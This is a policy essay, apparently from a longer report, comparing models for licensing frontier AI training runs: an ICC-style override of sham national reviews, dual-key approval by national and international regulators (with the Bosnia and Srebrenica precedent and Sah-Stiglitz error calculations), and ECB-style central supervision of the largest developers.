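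Only one of 14 Libyan suspects has reached the Court, surrendered by Germany, according to Amnesty International's *15 years after uprising against Gaddafi's rule impunity reigns fueling ongoing abuses* (2026). Italy arrested another, Osama Njeem, in January 2025 but flew him back to Libya the same month. Libya's justice ministry then refused to hand him over, insisting that its own courts were fully competent.

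### Britain and the problem of proving intent

Judges could establish fairly easily who was holding Gaddafi. It is much harder to assess a state that has working courts, investigates for years and punishes almost nobody.

In 2014 the ICC's prosecutor reopened a preliminary examination of British forces' treatment of detainees in Iraq between 2003 and 2008 (ICC). She found a reasonable basis to believe that soldiers had committed war crimes, including torture, rape and the murder of at least seven detainees. The Media Line reported that Britain's own investigation had dropped all but one of the complaints and led to no prosecutions. According to the human rights group REDRESS, the prosecutor also found that the army had not at first made a genuine effort to investigate independently.

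The ICC prosecutor nevertheless closed the examination on 9 December 2020 because she had found no evidence that Britain had shielded suspects from prosecution (*ICC drops probe into British war crimes in Iraq*). Human Rights Watch (2020) said it "defies belief" that Britain was willing to prosecute these crimes. Other critics argued that she had applied the wrong legal standard and that international justice was easier on powerful countries (Opinio Juris, *Never Two Without Three*). ECCHR, a human rights organisation that had submitted evidence to the prosecutor, stressed that the outcome depended on proof of intentional shielding, and in July 2021 it asked the prosecutor's office to reconsider.

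The decision is defensible under Article 17, because an honest investigation can fail for lack of evidence. But the army's poor early work probably made evidence harder to find later, so the state benefited from its own failure. An AI regulator that never ran demanding tests could benefit in a similar way, because there would be little evidence that it had licensed a dangerous model. A complainant would still have to prove that officials meant to protect the developer.

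### Subsidiarity allocates the task in advance

Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union sets out the principle of subsidiarity for powers the EU shares with its member states. The EU may act only if the member states can't sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. Kodirov (2018), in *Reinterpretation of the Scope of the Early Warning System by National Parliaments*, distinguishes subsidiarity, which concerns whether the EU should act at all, from proportionality, which concerns how it should act.

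Subsidiarity assigns a power according to how well states in general can exercise it, so nobody has to show that a particular state has failed. State A could have an excellent AI regulator and still lose a power because most other states couldn't exercise it well. It could also keep the power after mishandling one training run.

Under subsidiarity, different licensing powers would sit at different levels. States can audit data centres on their own territory, so that work could stay with them. An international body is better placed to set common safety standards, since a weak standard in one country exposes people in others. Examination is harder to assign because only a few states can test frontier models well.

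Subsidiarity might restrain an international AI body less than governments expect. A frontier model's risks cross borders, so the body could cite "scale or effects" to claim almost any power. A treaty would be safer if it listed the body's powers one by one.

### The yellow card

National parliaments have eight weeks to object that an EU proposal breaches subsidiarity, and each of the 27 countries has two votes, according to the European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism*. If objections reach a third of the votes (18 of 54), this is a "yellow card" and the Commission must review its proposal. A quarter is enough for proposals on justice and security. After the review, the Commission can keep, change or withdraw the proposal, but it must give reasons.

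Parliaments have used the yellow card three times. The vote counts for 2012 and 2013 come from Kreilinger (2016).

| Year | Proposal | Objections | The Commission's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rules on strikes and other collective action | 12 parliaments, 19 votes | Withdrew it but denied any breach of subsidiarity |
| 2013 | A European Public Prosecutor's Office | 14 parliaments, 18 votes | Kept it |
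| 2016 | Revised rules on workers posted abroad | 14 chambers in 11 countries | Kept it |

The Commission withdrew the 2012 proposal because it doubted it would win enough political support. A stronger procedure, the "orange card", needs a majority of the votes and lets the European Parliament or the member governments reject a proposal on subsidiarity grounds. It had never been used by 2025 (European Parliament 2025).

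The Commission has never accepted the legal argument in a yellow card, perhaps because it judges objections to its own proposals. The objections may also have been weak, since *National parliaments and political control of EU competences* argues that parliaments have interpreted their role too broadly. National AI regulators would probably do the same, objecting to a standard's content by claiming that the international body was not the right body to write it. An independent panel would be better placed than the international body to tell the two complaints apart.

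### Drafting the test for an AI licence

An AI treaty could adapt Article 17 of the Rome Statute by letting an international body step in when the home regulator has not examined an application, is unable to examine it, or has conducted a sham review. A regulator might be unable to act because it lacks staff, access to the model or the legal power to stop a training run.

The Court's "same case" rule would be useful here. If another state complained that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the home regulator couldn't answer by pointing to its tests for cyberattacks.

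Signs of a sham review could include the following:

- The regulator approved the run before it had the test results, or too soon afterwards to have studied them.
- It neither repeated any of the developer's tests nor had anyone else do so.
- A minister or senior official overruled the examiners without giving written reasons.
- The regulator relaxed the pass mark after seeing the results.
- It knew of a serious incident at the company and didn't ask about it.

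Article 17 of the Rome Statute treats unjustified delay as a sign that a state is unwilling to prosecute, because delay helps the suspect. Delay hurts a developer waiting for a licence, so in licensing the warning sign is a rushed approval, which suggests that the national regulator is favouring the developer.

Any one of these signs could have an innocent explanation. If a complainant proved two, the treaty could require the regulator to show that it had carried out a real examination. Nobody would then have to prove what officials intended, which was the obstacle in the British case. The panel would still have to avoid asking whether it would itself have granted the licence. Otherwise every disappointed state would appeal, and the panel would become a second licensing authority.

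The Court's rules on complaints are a good starting point. A member state or the Security Council can refer a situation, and the prosecutor can start an investigation if judges authorise it. The prosecutor may use information from private organisations and other reliable sources. For AI, any member state could complain, and so could a chief inspector at the international body, acting on evidence from outside testers or the developer's staff. The treaty should leave out anything like Article 16, which lets the Security Council suspend an investigation for 12 months at a time, because a political body could use that power to protect a developer until training was over.

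The inspector shouldn't also decide the case. A small panel of judges with technical advisers could do that, with no members from the home state or the complaining state. If the regulator had been careless or short of staff, the panel could send the application back with a deadline and offer help. If the regulator had been unwilling to review it properly, a second review would probably be another sham, so the international body would have to decide on the licence itself.

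### Stopping a run before it does harm

A criminal court deals with a crime that has already happened, so there are victims and usually some evidence, and a slow ruling can't make the original crime worse. A licensing panel would have to act before anything had gone wrong, without knowing whether anything would.

The Court's procedures are far too slow for licensing frontier AI. In the Gaddafi case, the final ruling on Libya's challenge came 750 days after it was filed, long enough for six consecutive training runs of 116 days. In the Al-Senussi case, the process took 478 days, based on the dates in the ICC's *Al-Senussi case* (2014). Njeem's challenge reached the judges on 30 April 2026. In November they confirmed that the Court had jurisdiction, but they allowed further submissions until 29 January 2027 on whether Libya should keep the case (ICC 2026).

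The Court's interim rules would also favour the developer. When a state challenges the Court's right to hear a case, the prosecutor must suspend the investigation until the judges decide. The Court let Libya keep Gaddafi in the meantime, although the arrest warrant remained valid (*Gaddafi can stay in Libya pending court's decision*, 2012). Under the same rule, an AI developer could finish its training run before the judges ruled.

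An AI treaty should therefore pause the run once a complaint passes a quick check. The developer could resume from its last checkpoint without losing much work, but if a 116-day run costs $1 billion, two weeks of idle computers cost about $120 million. A rival state might file a weak complaint just to cause that delay. The treaty could require evidence of at least one sign of a sham, allow each state one complaint per run, and end the pause after 14 days unless the panel extended it. Even before the check, the inspector could order the developer to keep its checkpoints and logs, much as the ICC's prosecutor can ask to preserve evidence while a state investigates.

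A slower panel would act too late for the run that prompted the complaint, but it could still be useful if it judged the regulator's record instead of a single run. If it found that A's regulator had conducted several sham reviews, the international body could handle all of A's applications for the next two years. This power would resemble the European Central Bank's power to take over supervision of a bank from a national supervisor, but would be broader. It would combine complementarity, which requires a finding of fault, with subsidiarity, which allocates authority in advance.

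### The training run under an override

State A's regulator approves the 10^27 FLOP run. Because the test results are ambiguous, State C can't argue that the approval alone proves the review was a sham. But on day 10, State C learns that the regulator decided in two days and repeated none of the developer's tests. State C complains, the panel pauses the run on day 12, and by day 26 it rules that the review was a sham. The international body then tests a checkpoint and decides whether training may continue.

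If the regulator had instead repeated the tests, recorded its examiners' doubts and required checks during training, C would lose, even if C's experts would have refused the licence. An override does not protect C from an honest mistake, and it gives an obedient regulator a reason to produce a better file next time.

Enforcement depends on State B, which hosts the data centre. B could shut down the run even if A objected, just as Germany surrendered a suspect whom Libya would not. It could also side with A and let the run continue. If the data centre were in A, as it might well be for an American or Chinese developer, no other state could carry out the order. The panel could declare the licence invalid, but A's government would decide whether to stop the run.

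## Dual-key approval by both regulators

Under dual-key approval, a developer gets a licence only if both the national and the international regulator agree. The international regulator examines every application itself and can refuse one without showing that the national regulator failed. This allows it to catch honest mistakes, which an override doesn't correct because it applies only to sham reviews.

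The home state can no longer permit a training run on its own, but it can still refuse one, so a hostile or careless international body can't force a dangerous run on it. A developer seeking an undeserved licence would have to persuade two institutions with different staff, budgets and political masters. An honest official under pressure at home could point out that an unjustified approval would be useless, because the second regulator would probably refuse.

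Requiring both regulators to approve a training run lets either one block a safe run, by mistake or to help a rival. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* avoids this problem by leaving pre-approval to each state, but the international agency it proposes can't stop a state from approving an unsafe run.

### How the errors combine

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of arranging reviewers who make mistakes. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if two reviewers accept it in turn, while in a "polyarchy" one acceptance is enough. If each reviewer accepts a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 2p − p². The hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects than the polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

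Dual-key approval is a hierarchy in this sense, although neither regulator is the other's superior. Suppose the national regulator approves 40% of unsafe runs, the international one approves 20%, and each wrongly refuses 10% of safe runs. If their errors are independent, 8% of unsafe runs get both approvals (0.4 × 0.2), and 19% of safe runs are refused by at least one regulator (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

| Whose approval the run needs | Unsafe runs approved | Safe runs refused |
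|---|---|---|
| National regulator only | 40% | 10% |
| International regulator only | 20% | 10% |
| Either one | 52% | 1% |
| Both, with independent errors | 8% | 19% |
| Both, with errors that overlap completely | 20% | 10% |

In the 1985 working-paper version, Sah and Stiglitz show that the choice between requiring both reviewers to accept a project and requiring only one depends on the projects that one reviewer would accept and the other would reject. If those projects, taken together, do more harm than good, both reviewers should have to accept.

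For a state that already licenses AI, the mixed reviews that matter are those of runs its own regulator would approve and the international one would refuse. If 20 of 100 applications are unsafe, that group will contain on average 6.4 unsafe runs and 7.2 safe ones. The second key is then worth having if the harm from an unsafe run is more than about 1.1 times the good from a safe one. If only one application in 100 is unsafe, the harm has to be about 28 times the good, which is still a low threshold for models that could cause a catastrophe.

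The same reasoning would justify a third key. Another regulator as strict as the international one would cut unsafe approvals to 1.6% but raise wrongful refusals to 27%. At some point developers would move to countries outside the treaty, and the formula does not include this effect.

### When both regulators read the same file

The 8% figure assumes that the two regulators' errors are independent, which is unlikely if both rely on the developer's own tests. In the worst case, the national regulator misses every unsafe run that the international one misses, so its review catches no additional ones and 20% of unsafe runs go ahead.

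Wrongful refusals also fall back to 10%, so the system would appear to work well. If their errors were independent, the regulators in this example would disagree about 18% of safe runs and 44% of unsafe ones. If two real regulators hardly ever disagreed, that would be a reason to check whether the second was doing its own work.

The international regulator therefore needs its own tests and people who can run them. It can share basic facts with the home regulator, such as the size of the run and the location of the machines. But the two regulators' evidence overlaps most before training starts, when both can examine only the developer's smaller models. Once training produces a checkpoint, each can test it separately, so a second key is probably more useful partway through a run than at the start.

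Secrecy is a serious obstacle. Chatham House, a London think tank, thinks China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training processes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make verification a key part of their draft agreement, which centres on a coalition led by the United States and China, because the parties don't trust each other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses methods that use oversight, proofs or infrastructure to check whether a country is keeping its commitments. Shih, Song and colleagues consider some more mature than others and call for more research and testing.

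Regulators may also become less careful because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. Under Sah and Stiglitz's assumptions, reviewers in a hierarchy should set a lower standard than reviewers in a polyarchy, because every project they accept gets a second check. That is sensible if both reviewers still examine each project properly. But suppose the national regulator starts approving 60% of unsafe runs and the international one 35%. Together they would approve 21%, slightly more than the international regulator used to approve alone.

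### Air strikes in Bosnia

The best-known dual key of this kind controlled NATO air power during the war in Bosnia. UN peacekeepers had a mandate to deter attacks on six "safe areas", including Sarajevo and Srebrenica, but they were lightly armed and depended on NATO aircraft. In August 1993 NATO governments agreed that air strikes would need consent from both the UN force commander and NATO's southern commander, according to the United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999). The UN Secretary-General also had to authorise the first use of air power.

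NATO hoped that the threat would make the Bosnian Serbs lift the siege of Sarajevo, while UN officials worried that the Serbs would retaliate against peacekeepers. The procedure did nothing to settle this disagreement.

The first request came in March 1994, after a Serb tank fired close to French peacekeepers at Bihać. Approval took so long that the aircraft never attacked. The following month, the UN and NATO both approved attacks near Goražde on two consecutive days. The Serbs then took about 150 UN personnel hostage. After a missile brought down a NATO aircraft, NATO's commander refused to approve any more attacks on small battlefield targets, so NATO as well as the UN withheld its key.

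In October 1994 the two organisations tried to make strikes quicker and more effective. NATO (1994) announced that each strike would normally have several authorised targets, but that commanders from both organisations would still choose them together.

### Srebrenica, July 1995

The Bosnian Serb army attacked Srebrenica on 6 July 1995. The commander of the Dutch peacekeepers there asked for air support that afternoon. His immediate superior agreed, but the chief of staff at the UN's Sarajevo headquarters discouraged the request because he thought it didn't meet the strict criteria for using air power. The same thing happened on 8 July. The next day, an aide at the higher headquarters in Zagreb confirmed that no request had arrived. The United Nations report calls this "technically true", since officials at the Sarajevo headquarters had turned the requests down.

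On the morning of 11 July, the Dutch soldiers waited in their bunkers for large air strikes that they believed NATO would launch automatically, while their superiors waited for them to report a new attack and ask for help. The battalion appears to have sent a request at 7:45 that did not reach Sarajevo until about 10:00, possibly because of an incorrect form or a broken fax line. NATO aircraft had been in the air since 6:00 and had to return to Italy to refuel.

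The Serbs resumed their attack at about 11:00. The UN's civilian representative approved air support at 12:17, four and a half hours after the battalion had apparently asked for it. Two aircraft dropped two bombs at about 14:40, after Srebrenica had fallen. When the Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch hostages, the Dutch defence minister asked the UN to halt the air attacks, and it did. Over the following days Serb forces executed thousands of men and boys.

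Admiral Leighton Smith, who had held the NATO key, said in a 1996 interview that the UN had blocked his requests for air strikes (RFE/RL, 1996). David Harland, a former UN official, blamed both the UN's command structure and confusing signals from the Security Council, according to RFE/RL. Kofi Annan, who had run UN peacekeeping at the time and signed the UN's report as Secretary-General, admitted that he and his colleagues had been deeply reluctant to use air power. Former decision-makers at a 2015 conference agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered the response (US Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2015).

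They were probably right, but the second key wasn't the only problem. The requests of 6 and 8 July failed inside the UN's chain of command, so a system with only a UN key would have failed too. NATO might have acted sooner by itself, though its commander wasn't responsible for the peacekeepers' safety. Having two keys did let each organisation blame the other or say it was still waiting for a request.

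### The same two keys, seven weeks later

The UN kept the dual key after Srebrenica but changed who held its side. In the *Letter dated 26 July 1995 from the Secretary-General* (1995), Boutros Boutros-Ghali explained that he was delegating the UN's authority over air strikes to the force commander, a general, to speed up decisions. NATO also made clear that troop concentrations could justify strikes if both commanders saw a serious threat to a safe area. The UN began moving peacekeepers out of places where the Serbs could seize them.

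On 28 August a mortar round killed 37 people at a market in Sarajevo. The force commander was away, so the UN key had passed to the general in Sarajevo. He got an exposed unit out of Serb-held territory and consented to air strikes at about 20:00, nine hours after the attack, without consulting his UN superiors. UN headquarters found out six hours later. NATO began a sustained air campaign in the early hours of 30 August, which helped end the war.

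A two-approval system could therefore produce a quick decision when an officer close to events held the UN key and had less reason to fear hostage-taking. But governments were also much more willing to use force after Srebrenica, and the effect of that can't be separated from the effect of the change in procedure.

The dual-key arrangement in Bosnia is a misleading comparison for starting a training run, because commanders there needed two approvals to stop an attack already under way, so every delay helped the attacker. A developer needs two approvals to begin something risky, and the risk doesn't grow while it waits. Delay still costs money, and occasionally it could reduce safety, for example if the developer needs to retrain a model to repair a dangerous flaw. A treaty could let one regulator approve such repairs provisionally while the other completes its review.

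The Bosnia comparison applies much better to stopping a training run. If both regulators had to agree to a suspension, a missing form could allow a dangerous run to continue. Either regulator should be able to suspend a run alone, and the treaty has to make this explicit. In Bosnia, UN officials feared that once they had approved air strikes, they might be unable to withdraw their approval. On 30 August, the UN's representative told the Bosnian Serb leader that UN officials were in no position to stop the strikes.

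Allowing either regulator to suspend a run alone makes wrongful suspensions more likely. If each regulator independently has a 5% chance of wrongly suspending a safe run, nearly 10% of safe runs will face at least one suspension. As with suspended recognition, the regulator should have to publish its evidence, and an independent panel should be able to lift the suspension. If the other regulator could lift it, a suspension would last only as long as both regulators supported it.

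### Who reviews first, and what silence means

One regulator can review an application before the other, roughly as national supervisors and the European Central Bank do with new bank licences in the euro area. This saves some work. In the example with 20 unsafe applications out of 100, the home regulator would refuse 20 in total, leaving 80 for the international one. But if each review takes 60 days, the developer waits 120 days instead of 60. The second regulator also knows that the first has approved the application and may find it awkward to disagree.

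There are so few frontier runs that the saving from reviewing applications in sequence hardly seems worth it. The regulators could instead work at the same time and keep their decisions sealed until both had finished. That would also prevent a home regulator from approving an application without proper scrutiny so that foreigners took the blame for refusing it.

A deadline protects the developer from endless review, but its effect depends on what happens if a regulator misses it. Under silent approval, as with seabed plans of work, a missed deadline counts as approval. Sah and Stiglitz found that requiring two acceptances gives the same result as letting either reviewer veto a project, as long as coordination costs nothing. But they assume that both reviewers always answer, and an understaffed regulator may fail to do so.

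Suppose the international regulator misses the deadline in 30% of cases and otherwise errs as before. If silence counts as approval, 17.6% of unsafe runs go ahead, more than twice the original 8%. If silence counts as refusal, that share falls to 5.6%, but 43% of safe runs are blocked. Governments that help fund the international body can also abuse either rule by leaving it with too few staff to meet its deadlines. A government can do this to get its leading AI company approved under the first rule, or to block a rival country's company under the second.

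Treating a regulator's silence as refusal is the safer default, but a missed deadline shouldn't end the application. The application could pass to a reserve team from another country's testing institute, which would have two weeks to decide. The run would still need an actual approval, and an office that stalled would lose its authority over the application.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a different way to handle deadlock, in this case over rules for using AI chips. A special processor would enforce the rules. New rules would need digital signatures from every approving state and would expire after a set period, such as three months. A majority could extend the existing rules, so one state could block a change but couldn't make the current rules lapse by refusing to sign.

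*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that small changes could require fewer signatures than large ones. A licence could similarly require both regulators to approve a new run or a large increase in its size, but only one to approve a short extension within agreed limits. Requiring many signatures for every change would be a mistake. If five states had to sign and each independently refused 10% of harmless changes, 41% of those changes would fail.

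### Appeals against a refusal

A developer with a safe model needs a remedy against a hostile regulator, but an appeal can easily undo the benefit of the second key. Suppose every refused developer appeals, and the judges overturn half of the wrongful refusals and, by mistake, a tenth of the correct ones. The share of safe runs refused falls from 19% to 9.5%. But the judges also let through a tenth of the 92% of unsafe runs that were refused, so the share of unsafe runs that go ahead rises from 8% to 17.2%.

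Judges should therefore not decide whether a model is safe. They could check whether the regulator followed its procedure, gave technical reasons and ignored matters such as trade disputes. If the regulator failed any of these checks, the judges would send the application to new examiners. A regulator that wanted to refuse for political reasons would then need test results that others could try to reproduce.

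### Who holds the international key?

A technical office would be less exposed to vote-trading than a council of governments, but its staff would still have nationalities and careers at home. The UN had this problem in Bosnia. In 1993 the commander of a Nordic battalion, on instructions from the Swedish government, refused a UN order to send troops to Srebrenica. In July 1995 several of the officers who discouraged the Dutch battalion's requests were also Dutch. The UN's report doesn't accuse them of taking orders from The Hague, but an AI regulator with a similar chain of command would find it hard to look impartial.

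The office could employ permanent staff and bar citizens of the home state and its main rivals from deciding a case. This rule would exclude many of the best experts, since few countries have frontier developers. Letting those experts run the tests but not decide the case would be a reasonable compromise.

It is much harder to see why a leading AI state would accept the second key. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home. The best reason to accept is that the key would also apply to rivals. Washington would accept a possible veto over American runs in return for an independent check on Chinese ones, and Beijing would get the reverse. Neither would gain much unless the international regulator could detect a dangerous run in the other country.

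### The 10^27 FLOP run with two keys

State A's regulator approves the run. The international regulator sees the same ambiguous results from smaller models and isn't satisfied, so the run can't start. Because both must approve, it matters much less whether A's regulator gave its honest judgment or just did as it was told. But A may suspect that the refusal was political, and the test results are too unclear to prove otherwise.

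The international regulator could instead approve the first 30 days, on condition that both regulators test a checkpoint before training continues. If the full run costs $1 billion, the developer risks losing about $260 million if the run is stopped there. State C has no key, but it can send evidence to the international regulator, and either regulator can stop the run if the checkpoint looks dangerous. If the regulators mistakenly refuse a safe and useful model, people in C lose its benefits too.

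State B has to keep its data centre closed to any run that lacks both approvals. If the machines were in State A, its government could ignore a missing approval. Chips that stopped working when their rules expired would make it harder for State A to do so. With a three-month limit, the chips would stop at about day 90 of the 116-day run unless enough of the approving states signed an extension. State A would have had to install such chips before the dispute began.

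## Central licensing of the largest developers: the euro-area banking model

Dual-key approval requires two regulators to agree on every application. The euro area instead divides its banks between regulators, mainly by size. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the large ones directly, and national authorities supervise the rest under its guidance. An AI version would put the largest developers under a central regulator and leave smaller companies to their home states.

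EU governments created this system, the Single Supervisory Mechanism, in October 2013, after the euro crisis. Doubts about a country's debts had weakened its banks, and the weak banks had further strained its public finances. National supervisors already coordinated their work, but the governments concluded in the recitals of the founding regulation that "mere coordination is not enough" (reprinted in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision*, 2026).

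### The case for supervising from the centre

An official at the ECB in Frankfurt has less to gain from an Italian bank's success than an official in Rome does, so a central supervisor should be less inclined to protect national champions. Economists have tested this prediction with data on euro-area banks.

A central regulator can also compare companies. A national regulator with a single frontier developer can't easily tell whether that developer's tests are unusually weak, but one that examined every frontier developer would notice if a company ran half as many tests as the others. Central licensing would also bring scarce experts into one office and give each company one main examiner.

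The drawback of central licensing is that a mistake by the central regulator affects every large developer at once. A developer that wanted lenient treatment would also have only one institution to win over.

### Which banks count as significant

Under Article 6(4) of the 2013 regulation, a bank normally comes under direct ECB supervision if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its assets exceed €30 billion.
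- Its assets exceed 20% of its country's GDP, unless they are below €5 billion.
- The national authority considers it important to the domestic economy, and the ECB agrees after examining its balance sheet.
- It has subsidiaries in more than one participating country and a large share of its assets or liabilities abroad, and the ECB decides that this makes it significant.
- It has requested or received aid directly from one of the euro area's rescue funds.
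- It is one of the three most significant banks in its country.

The ECB has directly supervised 112 banking groups since 1 January 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, national authorities supervised 1,828 smaller ones, which held about 15% of the sector's assets. The ECB therefore covers most of the sector's assets by supervising fewer than 6% of the groups. Size isn't the only criterion for direct supervision, since 16 of the 111 significant banks in statistics from the ECB (2025) had less than €30 billion in assets.

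The ECB assesses a corporate group as a whole, so a bank can't avoid ECB supervision by splitting itself into subsidiaries. A bank can become significant by buying another bank. CREDITAS, for example, came under ECB supervision in June 2026 after taking control of the Maltese group MDB, according to the ECB's *Changes to the list of significant supervised entities from last update* (2026). A bank's status changes only after a substantial, lasting change in its circumstances, which prevents it from moving back and forth between supervisors.

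### How a bank gets its licence

The division by size doesn't apply to licences. Under Article 14, every new bank goes through the same procedure:

1. The applicant applies to the national authority in the country where it wants to set up the bank.
2. The national authority rejects the application if it doesn't meet the conditions in national law. The ECB has no part in this decision.
3. If the application does meet them, the authority sends the ECB a draft decision to grant the licence.
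4. The draft counts as adopted unless the ECB objects within ten working days, which it can extend once by another ten. It may object only if the bank doesn't meet the conditions in EU law, and it must give its reasons in writing.

Licensing in the euro area is therefore a form of dual-key approval in which the ECB's silence counts as approval. The ECB's own rules, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 78 ECB decisions on applications* (2014), also require it to make an actual decision within the ten days. That may be long enough to check a bank's capital and managers, especially after a national authority has prepared the file, but it is hardly long enough to repeat dangerous-capability tests on an AI model.

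The ECB received notice of 14 licence applications in 2025. One applicant withdrew after a negative assessment but before a formal decision. Anyone checking an AI regulator for rubber-stamping should therefore count withdrawn applications as well as refusals.

The ECB can also withdraw a licence on its own initiative after consulting the national authority. If that authority is responsible for winding up failed banks, it can ask for a delay to protect financial stability. The delay makes sense because closing a bank suddenly can cause panic. An AI treaty could allow a similar delay for a model that hospitals or power companies depend on. But a training run has no customers yet, so the regulator should be able to stop it immediately.

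### The people who do the supervising

A joint supervisory team of EU and national officials supervises each significant bank. In July 2026, for example, the head of the ECB's Supervisory Board told banks to send their supervisory teams plans for dealing with AI-enabled cyberattacks (MLex, *Big banks should submit AI cybersecurity action plan by Oct. 31*, 2026).

The ECB can inspect a bank without warning. If the bank resists, the national authority must help, sealing offices and records where necessary. A national judge may check that the ECB's order is genuine and that any use of force is proportionate, but may not ask whether the inspection is necessary. The ECB can also restrict a bank's business, remove managers and impose fines of up to 10% of annual turnover.

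One part of this work resembles the examination of AI models. Large banks often use their own mathematical models to calculate how much capital they need, and they ask the ECB to approve major changes to those models. The ECB began 77 investigations of such models in 2025, more than 90% of them at a bank's request. The investigations produced an average of 16 findings each, almost half of them severe. Examiners with good access can evidently find serious problems even when a company has prepared its own application.

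A joint team would also suit AI because officials from the home state might already have clearance to see that state's secrets, and their presence would reassure a government that feared foreign espionage. But those officials could warn the developer about an inspection or argue for leniency. The central regulator should therefore choose the team's leader from another country and make sure that the leader can report to it without the home state's consent.

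### The power to take over a smaller bank

Small banks can threaten financial stability too. Article 6(5)(b) therefore lets the ECB take over the direct supervision of any bank when necessary for "consistent application of high supervisory standards". It can act at the national authority's request or on its own initiative after consulting that authority. Unlike the override modelled on the International Criminal Court, this power doesn't require proof that the national authority is unwilling or unable to do its job.

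The Latvian regulator asked the ECB to supervise PNB Banka directly because the bank had brought an international arbitration case against Latvia, according to The Baltic Times' *ECB will take over direct supervision of AS PNB Banka in Latvia* (2019). The bank had also accused the head of Latvia's central bank of corruption, which he denied. Its assets of €550 million were less than 2% of the €30 billion threshold, according to Reuters' *Latvian bank that accused central bank head to be wound up* (2019). The ECB (2019) notified the bank on 4 March 2019 and took over its supervision on 4 April. On 15 August it declared that the bank was failing because its debts exceeded its assets.

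An official at a national AI regulator may be afraid to refuse a licence to a national champion. The official could ask the central regulator to decide instead, and a treaty should protect officials who do this from dismissal.

PNB Banka's case also shows how slowly courts can respond. The bank challenged the take-over, but the General Court did not rule until December 2022, more than three years after the bank had failed (*PNB Banka v ECB*).

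The ECB also uses the take-over power for banks close to a threshold. According to its *Significance Assessment* (2025), the ECB was already supervising Revolut's European holding company in Lithuania under this power before the company passed the GDP threshold. When another Lithuanian bank, Artea, no longer qualified as one of the country's top three, the ECB used the same power to keep supervising it. This flexibility would be valuable for AI, where a small developer could reach the frontier within one training run.

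But a central regulator can take over only the cases it knows about. National banking authorities have to notify the ECB of important procedures and send it important draft decisions about smaller banks. The ECB also keeps a list of 105 "high-impact" banks among these smaller banks. An AI regulator could keep a similar list of developers whose training runs are within a factor of ten of the threshold.

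### Does the national authority act in its own right?

Landeskreditbank, a development bank owned by the German state of Baden-Württemberg, had more than €30 billion in assets but wanted to stay under German supervision. It argued that the German authorities could supervise it at least as well as the ECB. The regulation allows exceptions in "particular circumstances", but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2019) that the bank would have had to show that national supervision would achieve the regulation's aims better than the ECB could.

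The judges also held that the ECB has exclusive competence over banks of every size for the tasks the regulation gives it. When national authorities supervise smaller banks, they carry out some of those tasks under the ECB's control.

Less than three months later, Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, took the opposite view. It held that national authorities use their own original powers when they supervise smaller banks (*If interpreted strictly, the framework for the European Banking Union does not*, 2019). The court upheld the regulation on that basis, but said that transferring all banking supervision to the ECB would exceed what the EU treaties allow. Anzini also finds the EU court's argument unconvincing (*What Role is left for National Authorities within the Single Supervisory Mechanism?*, 2019).

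The ECB can take over supervision of a small bank whether national regulators act in their own right or on its behalf. But the distinction would matter in an AI treaty that failed to mention some new power, such as the power to limit how a company uses a model internally. National regulators acting in their own right would keep that power, while those acting for the central regulator might need its permission. The treaty should say which rule applies, and leaving unlisted powers with the states would probably make it easier for governments to sign.

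### Which court hears the complaint?

When two regulators contribute to a decision, a company may not know which one to sue. Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, held a large stake in Banca Mediolanum through his company Fininvest. The Bank of Italy proposed that the ECB oppose the holding because of his conviction for tax fraud, and the ECB did so in October 2016. Faced with this problem, Berlusconi and Fininvest sued in both the Italian and the EU courts.

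The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *The Court of Justice alone has jurisdiction to determine whether the legality* (2018) that which courts can review a decision depends on who has the real power to make it. The Bank of Italy's proposal didn't bind the ECB, so only the EU courts could review the ECB's decision, including any mistakes in the proposal. If a national decision does bind the EU body, national courts review it. This rule is meant to stop two courts from reaching contradictory conclusions about the same decision.

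Under this rule, an AI developer would sue in its home courts if its home regulator rejected its application, and in an international court if the central regulator did. A challenge to a silent approval would presumably also go to the international court, because the draft counts as the central regulator's own decision. Bobić (2024) nevertheless argues in *The Single Supervisory Mechanism* that the mixed structure makes it less clear how an individual can hold supervisors to account.

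Berlusconi's side eventually won. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prudential supervision of credit institutions* (2024), the ECB had no right to oppose his stake because he had only kept what he owned before the relevant rules applied. By then almost eight years had passed and his heirs were pursuing the case. An AI developer with a good argument against a refusal would need an answer within weeks.

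### What could replace €30 billion?

Computing power is the easiest measure to use before training starts, but a fixed threshold, such as the FRONTIER Act's 10^26 FLOP, goes out of date as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model after three years with an eighth of the computation, well below the threshold. The regulator would need to lower the threshold regularly, and governments would need to allow this without a treaty amendment.

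A capability test measures the danger more directly, but nobody can run it on a model that doesn't exist yet. The central regulator could instead classify the company by its earlier models. Once one of them had shown dangerous abilities in testing, all of the company's later frontier training runs would need a central licence. This would miss a new company's first dangerous model, so it can't be the only criterion.

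Revenue is easy to audit and hard to hide for long, but it is a poor guide to developers that keep their best model for internal research or publish the weights for free. The number of users has the same weakness, although it is a good measure of how many countries have an interest in the licence.

As in the euro area, meeting any one of several criteria should be enough to bring a company under central licensing. The main criteria should be computing power and the capabilities of the company's past models, with reach as an additional criterion to cover models that are less capable but very widely used.

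The GDP condition is also worth adapting. A national authority may be reluctant to upset a bank that is large compared with its country's economy. Similarly, a government would have a stronger motive to protect an AI developer that makes up a large share of its country's stock market, so a treaty could lower the computing threshold for that developer. The condition on rescue money could apply to developers that train on computers paid for by several governments.

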